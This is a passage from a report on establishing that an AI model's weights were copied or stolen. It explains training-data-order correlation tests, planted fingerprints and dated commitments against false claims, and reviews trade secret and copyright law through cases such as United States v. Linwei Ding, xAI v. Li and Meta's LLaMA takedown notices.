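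Suppose five examples, listed in training order, have probability ranks of 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, where 5 is the most probable. Ignoring signs, the differences between training position and rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders of five examples, eight would give a correlation at least this high. The p-value is therefore 8/120, or 0.067, which isn't convincing.

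Real correlations are much smaller, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can still be strong evidence if there are enough examples. When n is large, a correlation of ρ over n examples is approximately ρ × √n standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.02 over 100,000 examples therefore gives 6.3 standard deviations and a p-value of about 10^(−10). Some texts are easier for every model to predict, and the examiner can correct for this by subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-probabilities, which reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

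Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training data and data order are public. They queried 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The p-value was at most 10^(−8) in all but six cases. In three of those six, the later fine-tuning had badly damaged the model, so a thief who escaped detection this way would be left with a model of little value.

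The signal also survives much further training. One OLMo model was trained on another 544 billion tokens after the period whose data order the researchers tested, and they still got a p-value below 10^(−10), using 64 million tokens of queries. For a second model, trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, they needed 256 million tokens of queries to get below 10^(−4). A host might well notice and block that much unusual traffic. The test works best when the service reports token probabilities, but the researchers also got low p-values by estimating those probabilities from text answers.

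The order test exposed an error in a public model's documentation. Pythia's developers said they had trained one model on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test linked it to the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^(−60).

The researchers also tried to identify a model from existing text, without questioning it. They repeated the last part of a training run several times with the data in a new order, and checked whether the text was more probable under the original model than under the retrained versions. On OLMo 2 7B, with two retrained versions, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001. In experiments with much smaller models, the method stopped working once the suspect model had been trained further by an amount equal to 1% of the original run.

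This method changes nothing in the model, so it can't reduce quality, and it doesn't depend on a secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't report how compression or merging with an unrelated model affects the method, though their tests included models made by averaging several fine-tuned versions of the same original.

### Fingerprints invented after the fact

An accuser may also be dishonest. Suppose a company wants to claim a competitor's successful model as its own. It asks the model ten peculiar questions, writes down the answers and says it planted these pairs a year ago. Every answer will match, but the 1 in 8 million calculation doesn't apply because the company chose the pairs after seeing the model's answers.

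*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* says that preventing false claims requires a trusted third party. Chain & Hash makes false claims harder by having a hash function determine the answers for each owner, so an accuser can no longer present whatever a competitor's model says as the expected answers. But if three matches out of ten are enough, an accuser could collect many of the model's answers and try different sets of questions until the hash function produces three matches. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a match per question, this would take about 8 million attempts on average, which a computer can make in seconds. Requiring all ten to match would raise the number to 10^30.

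A dated commitment prevents this more directly. Before releasing the model, the owner writes the questions, the answers, the number of attempts and the threshold for a match into a file. The owner adds a long random string, so that nobody can discover the contents by testing guesses against the file's hash, and has the hash entered in a public log or held by a notary. In a later dispute, the owner gives the file to an examiner, who checks it against the hash. The hash must have been recorded before the suspect model's release, or the owner could have copied the answers from that model. Committing to each secret separately lets the owner reveal ten and keep the others for future cases.

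The commitment should also cover the hash of the owner's model, because a thief could add a fingerprint to a stolen model and then accuse the real owner. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* put three fingerprints into one Llama 2 model, one after another, and could still read all of them. An examiner with access to both models can tell which is the original, because the thief's copy will contain both fingerprints and the original only the owner's.

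A commitment proves that the accuser had the secret questions and answers on a certain date, but not that they reached the suspect model through stolen weights. An accuser might hide them in a public dataset and wait for competitors to train on it. The examiner should therefore search public data for the questions and answers, and ask the questions of other models that may have trained on the same data.

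A neutral examiner can also run the test without showing either side the questions beforehand. The examiner can open ordinary accounts, mix the secret questions with harmless ones and record the answers. If the accuser ran the test alone, the competitor could reasonably object that the accuser had invented the answers or reported only the successful attempts.

For the training-order test, the owner should commit to the order of the examples before training begins. Otherwise, an accuser could sort the examples afterwards by the probability the suspect model assigns them and get a perfect correlation. To protect confidential data, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the record, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles.

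### Separating two companies' work on the same base

A fingerprint identifies every model descended from the one it was planted in. If Moonshot had marked Kimi K2.5, the mark might well appear in Cursor's Composer and every other product built on Kimi K2.5. A company that fine-tunes a public model therefore has to plant its own mark during or after fine-tuning. The table shows how this applies to each kind of evidence.

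| Evidence from the suspect | Access needed | Can it distinguish two companies' versions of one base? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format, style or similar answers | Text | No |
| Secrets planted by the developer of the base | Text | No |
| Secrets planted by the company that fine-tuned it | Text | Yes, if they stayed private |
| EverTracer | Token probabilities | Yes, if the owner chose the texts at random and kept the choice private |
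| KinGuard | Text | Yes, if the stories stayed private |
| Order of the base model's training data | Token probabilities, or many text answers | No |
| Order of the company's own fine-tuning data | Token probabilities, or many text answers | In principle |

EverTracer can work even with a public news collection. A rival's model trained on the whole collection would memorize the new texts as well as the planted ones, so the planted ones wouldn't stand out.

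The last row has the strongest theoretical basis but the least evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues say their test applies to any single phase of training in which the developer shuffled the data, which would include fine-tuning. But their experiments used the order of pretraining data, with up to a million examples. A fine-tuning set may have only 10,000, in which case a correlation of 0.02 would give a p-value of about 0.02. Stronger memorization of a short, recent training run might raise the correlation, but that needs testing. Repeating a short fine-tuning run on reshuffled data would take much less compute than repeating pretraining, so the comparison with alternative versions may be more practical here.

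Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model generates many of its own training examples. Later attempts are usually better than earlier ones, and any good model may assign them higher probability, whether or not it is a copy. The order of these attempts therefore isn't random in the way the test requires. An owner could instead use the order of the tasks, if a program had shuffled them.

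The order of the fine-tuning data might also show whether a thief copied the owner's weights or trained a new model on the owner's data. The intruders at Fireworks took datasets as well as incomplete models. If a stolen dataset contained the owner's fingerprint texts, a model trained on it would memorize them, and EverTracer and KinGuard would flag that model just as they would flag a copy of the weights. But someone training a new model would normally reshuffle the data, so only a model descended from the owner's weights should reflect the owner's order.

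## Trade secret and copyright law applied to model weights

Technical evidence that a model is a copy helps in court only if the owner has a legal claim. Some claims don't depend on who owns the weights. Breaking into a host is a crime under computer-misuse laws whatever the intruder takes, and an employee or customer who leaks a model has usually broken a contract. But these claims apply only to the intruder and the people who signed the contract. To stop another company from running the stolen model, the owner needs a right that also binds third parties. Trade secret law can provide one, but it is much less certain that copyright can.

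### Conditions for a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. An EU directive of the same year requires member states to offer similar protection. Under both, information qualifies if it is secret, if it has economic value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

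A fine-tuned model can be secret even if most of its components are public. The directive covers information that isn't generally known "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", which fits a model made from a public base and perhaps a public dataset. But the owner can claim only what they added, which in the earlier example of a merged Llama adapter is confined to 8% of the weights.

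Value is easy to show for a product like Composer, which Cursor sells and rivals would want to download, but harder to show for a light fine-tune that any engineer could repeat in an afternoon. The DTSA excludes information that others can readily obtain by proper means, including reverse engineering and independent development.

Trade secret law is a better remedy for copied files than for distillation, because a rival that buys access to a service and trains on its answers can argue that it only studied a product on sale. The owner would reply that the terms of service forbid this. It could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect insurance quotes from a public website might be improper because of the quantity taken, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

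Most arguments are likely to be about the protective measures. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, lists those that Elon Musk's company xAI described in a lawsuit over its Grok model. xAI said it gave only a small group access to the model's code, required multifactor login for cloud storage, limited transfers to outside systems and watched for unusual downloads. It also said that employees signed confidentiality agreements and that those who left had to certify that they had returned or deleted everything.

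An owner whose model runs on a host's servers needs comparable measures there. Giving the weights to a host doesn't end their secrecy if the host has a duty of confidentiality, so the contract should state that duty and extend it to the host's suppliers. The owner should also limit which staff and programs can download the files. The measures only have to be reasonable, so a successful break-in doesn't prove that they were inadequate. But a defendant would point to a valid access token in the owner's public code, or to customer-managed encryption that the host offered and the owner declined.

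### Publication and later users

A leaked model that has spread widely is no longer secret. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because by then so many others had republished it that it was probably no longer secret. The court added that a brief or obscure posting might not end secrecy. An owner may therefore keep the secret by getting a leaked model removed within hours, but probably not after waiting a week.

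The person who leaked the weights remains liable for the damage. Other users are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the weights improperly. A company that innocently downloads a stolen model is unlikely to be liable until the owner sends it convincing evidence of the theft. If the model is still secret at that point, continued use can become unlawful, so the owner has a reason to notify suspected users early. The EU directive also covers goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, which might include a product built on a copy that has been fine-tuned further.

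### The arguments over copyright

Copyright would be more useful than trade secret law after a leak because it survives publication. But it may not protect model weights, because a training program calculates them and no person chooses any of the numbers.

US copyright law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the applicant had named an AI system as the only author of a picture. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts doesn't by itself make someone the author of a model's output, because the user doesn't control how the model expresses the idea. The Office was considering texts and pictures, but an opponent of copyright in weights could similarly argue that the developer chooses the data, the rewards and when to stop training, while an automatic process sets the weights. Copyright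 also doesn't protect methods, and the Supreme Court decided in 1991 that hard work alone doesn't make something eligible for copyright.

The owner's best reply is probably to compare weights with ordinary software. A compiler automatically turns a programmer's source code into numbers, and US courts have protected those numbers since the 1980s. Weights are also numbers that make a computer produce a certain result, and many human choices went into them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a compiler preserves the programmer's expression in another form, while training doesn't translate the developer's program into weights. Whatever expression the weights contain comes largely from other people's texts.

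Copyright law in Europe is slightly more favourable to owners. EU law requires a work to reflect its author's free and creative choices, which raises much the same problem. But British law also protects some works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. An owner would still have to show that a file of weights is an original literary work, and the British government has considered abolishing this protection.

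No American or European court appears to have settled whether copyright protects model weights. An owner shouldn't rely on copyright alone, but has little reason to leave it out of a claim.

In November 2025, two courts disagreed on whether model weights contain copies of the works used in training. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy because they didn't store the pictures. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies.

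The Munich reasoning might help the owner of a stolen model. If the owner's staff wrote some of the training texts and the model memorised them, anyone copying the weights would also be copying those texts, which have human authors. Stories planted as a fingerprint could work this way if a person wrote them. This argument is untested and would protect only the memorised texts.

### Meta's notices after the LLaMA leak

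Meta relied on copyright in 2023 after the weights of its LLaMA models leaked. In February it had begun giving the models to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and the files spread through file-sharing networks. Meta then sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to sites including GitHub, where one target was a program that downloaded the leaked files.

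A copyright takedown notice is only a claim. A site that removes the material promptly avoids liability for damages, so it has a strong reason to comply without asking whether copyright in weights exists. The user who posted it can object, and the site may then restore the material unless the complainant sues. Meta's notices over LLaMA didn't lead to a court ruling on whether it owned a copyright in the model. They made the files harder to find on large sites, but copies kept circulating. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for general download and allowed commercial use.

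### United States v. Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case concerns the theft of training technology rather than weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During this period, Ding was also founding an AI company in China, and he told investors he could build such a computer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

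In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it would. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found insufficient evidence of either and set aside the espionage convictions, but he upheld the others (Reuters (2026), *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

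ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The theft convictions didn't require proof that anyone had built a supercomputer from the documents. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intended it to benefit someone other than its owner and knew that this would harm the owner. A thief who copied an adapter could be guilty under the same law without ever running it.

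### xAI v. Li and xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of xAI's "entire code base", so this case too was mainly about something other than weights. xAI said that Li had admitted the theft in writing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

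The first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is that Li breached his confidentiality agreement, and xAI won its first order on that basis. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required Li to hand over devices and accounts for a forensic search. It also barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. The order mentions only breaches of the agreement and otherwise refers to reasons the judge gave at the hearing, so Beck Reed Riden seems to go too far in treating it as a finding that xAI would probably win its trade secret claim.

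Li was also under criminal investigation and invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. On 9 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. A hearing on a longer-lasting order was due that December. These interim steps did not decide whether Li had stolen a trade secret. An owner who sues a suspected thief may face the same obstacle, because the person who knows where the copies are has good reason to stay silent.

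xAI did worse in a separate suit against OpenAI. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees". In a tentative view before one hearing, Lin said that xAI's argument about one worker came close to "imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*. In June she dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend the complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

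The order against Li made the second case harder to win. OpenAI withdrew its job offer and Li never started work there, so xAI couldn't plausibly claim that OpenAI had used anything he took. The owner of a stolen model could face a similar choice, because stopping the thief quickly limits the damage but may leave no evidence against the company that wanted the model.

### A Chinese ruling on copied parameters

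None of these American cases produced a ruling specifically on stolen weights. The closest known decision comes from China and concerns an image model. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Douyin had an effect that turned users' faces into comic-style drawings, and a rival app offered a similar effect using a model with largely the same structure and weights. The court treated the copying as unfair competition, so it could protect the investment in the model without first finding that the weights were a copyrighted work.

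The dispute concerned two commercial apps, so it offers little guidance on a break-in at a host. But it shows that a court can act on a comparison of weights. An American or European court wouldn't have to follow the decision, and a less publicised case about stolen weights may exist elsewhere.

### Limits set by the base model's licence

A company that fine-tunes a public model can own, at most, what it added. It can't stop anyone from using the base model or fine-tuning it for the same purpose. It also can't claim the full value of the finished model as its loss, since a thief could have downloaded the base model legally.

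Licences for base models differ in what they let a company keep when it fine-tunes the model. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, the company owns its modifications, as far as Meta is concerned. If it distributes the result, it must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. It loses the licence if it sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes its rights. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which covers many of Alibaba's Qwen models, let a company keep its version private, so they are compatible with trade secrecy. A licence that required the company to publish its modified weights would be incompatible with trade secrecy, at least once that duty applied.

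A company that has broken the base model's licence has a weaker case against a thief. The original LLaMA was licensed for research only, so a business that secretly sold a fine-tuned version would have to reveal its own breach to sue someone who stole it. The breach wouldn't entitle the thief to the files, but it could affect what a court awarded the business.

The uncertainty about copyright also affects licences. If copyright does not cover weights, a licence is only a contract. It binds only those who accepted it, which may not include someone who got the files from a third party. This is also true of a fine-tuned model, so an owner who gives copies to customers should have each of them sign a confidentiality agreement and not rely on a licence file stored beside the weights.

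### What the owner has to prove

In a US civil case, the owner must show that its account is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Different technical evidence bears on each part of the claim:

| Point to prove | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner had the model first and kept it secret | Signed checkpoints, dated commitments, access rules, contracts | Shows nothing about the suspect |
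| The suspect, or its source, had access | Download logs, tokens used, network records, employment history | Access may have been authorised, or the logs may be missing |
| The suspect's model is a copy | Planted secrets, comparison of changes from the base, matching unusual errors | A match with the public base proves nothing |
| The owner lost money or the suspect gained | Sales, prices, training costs, how long the model kept its lead | Newer models may explain the lost sales |

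Evidence of access matters even when a fingerprint test gives a very small p-value. Suppose a test detects 60% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of independently made models. An owner tests 10,000 models, including 100 copies. The test flags 60 copies and 99 independent models, so a flagged model has only a 38% chance of being a copy, which isn't enough even in a civil case. Now suppose the owner tests only models from companies linked to a known leak, and 1,000 of these 3,000 models are copies. The test flags 600 copies and 20 independent models, so the chance rises to 97%.

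Courts have accepted indirect evidence of copying in cases about ordinary software. Beck Reed Riden describes a case in which a judge let a claim proceed because two programs shared peculiar bugs. The errors that Llama3-V shared with MiniCPM would support the same kind of argument. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a maker of self-driving software won an early order against a competitor founded by its former chief executive. An expert had testified that nobody could have independently developed what the competitor demonstrated ten weeks after an employee left WeRide.

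The firm worries mainly that an outsider can't tell whether stolen code helped to shape a finished AI model, and that the company suing can't demand internal records until a judge has found the complaint plausible. Stolen weights should be easier to trace than stolen code, because the thief runs the weights themselves. If the suspect offers its model to the public, the owner can test it for planted secrets before suing and include the result in the complaint. A court could then order the suspect to preserve and disclose the weights for a direct comparison. This advantage disappears if the suspect used the stolen model only to produce training data for a new one.

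Under the DTSA, a court can award damages for the owner's loss plus any further gain by the thief, or else a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, it can award up to twice that sum in addition. An owner whose sales have barely changed may therefore do better to claim the thief's gain, measured by the training costs the thief avoided. However damages are measured, a case can take longer than a model lasts. Ding was sentenced more than four years after the copying began, while Composer 2 lasted only about four months.

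None of the American cases tested a model fingerprint, and the court in the Beijing case relied on a direct comparison of two models. If a court has ruled on a planted or statistical fingerprint, the decision has attracted little notice. A US judge would first decide whether the jury could hear the evidence, based partly on whether anyone had tested the method, how often it errs and whether other experts accept it. A test with randomly chosen planted answers would be fairly easy to defend because its false-alarm rate has a known limit. The false-alarm rate for comparing two companies' changes to the same base model is still unknown, so that comparison would be harder to defend.
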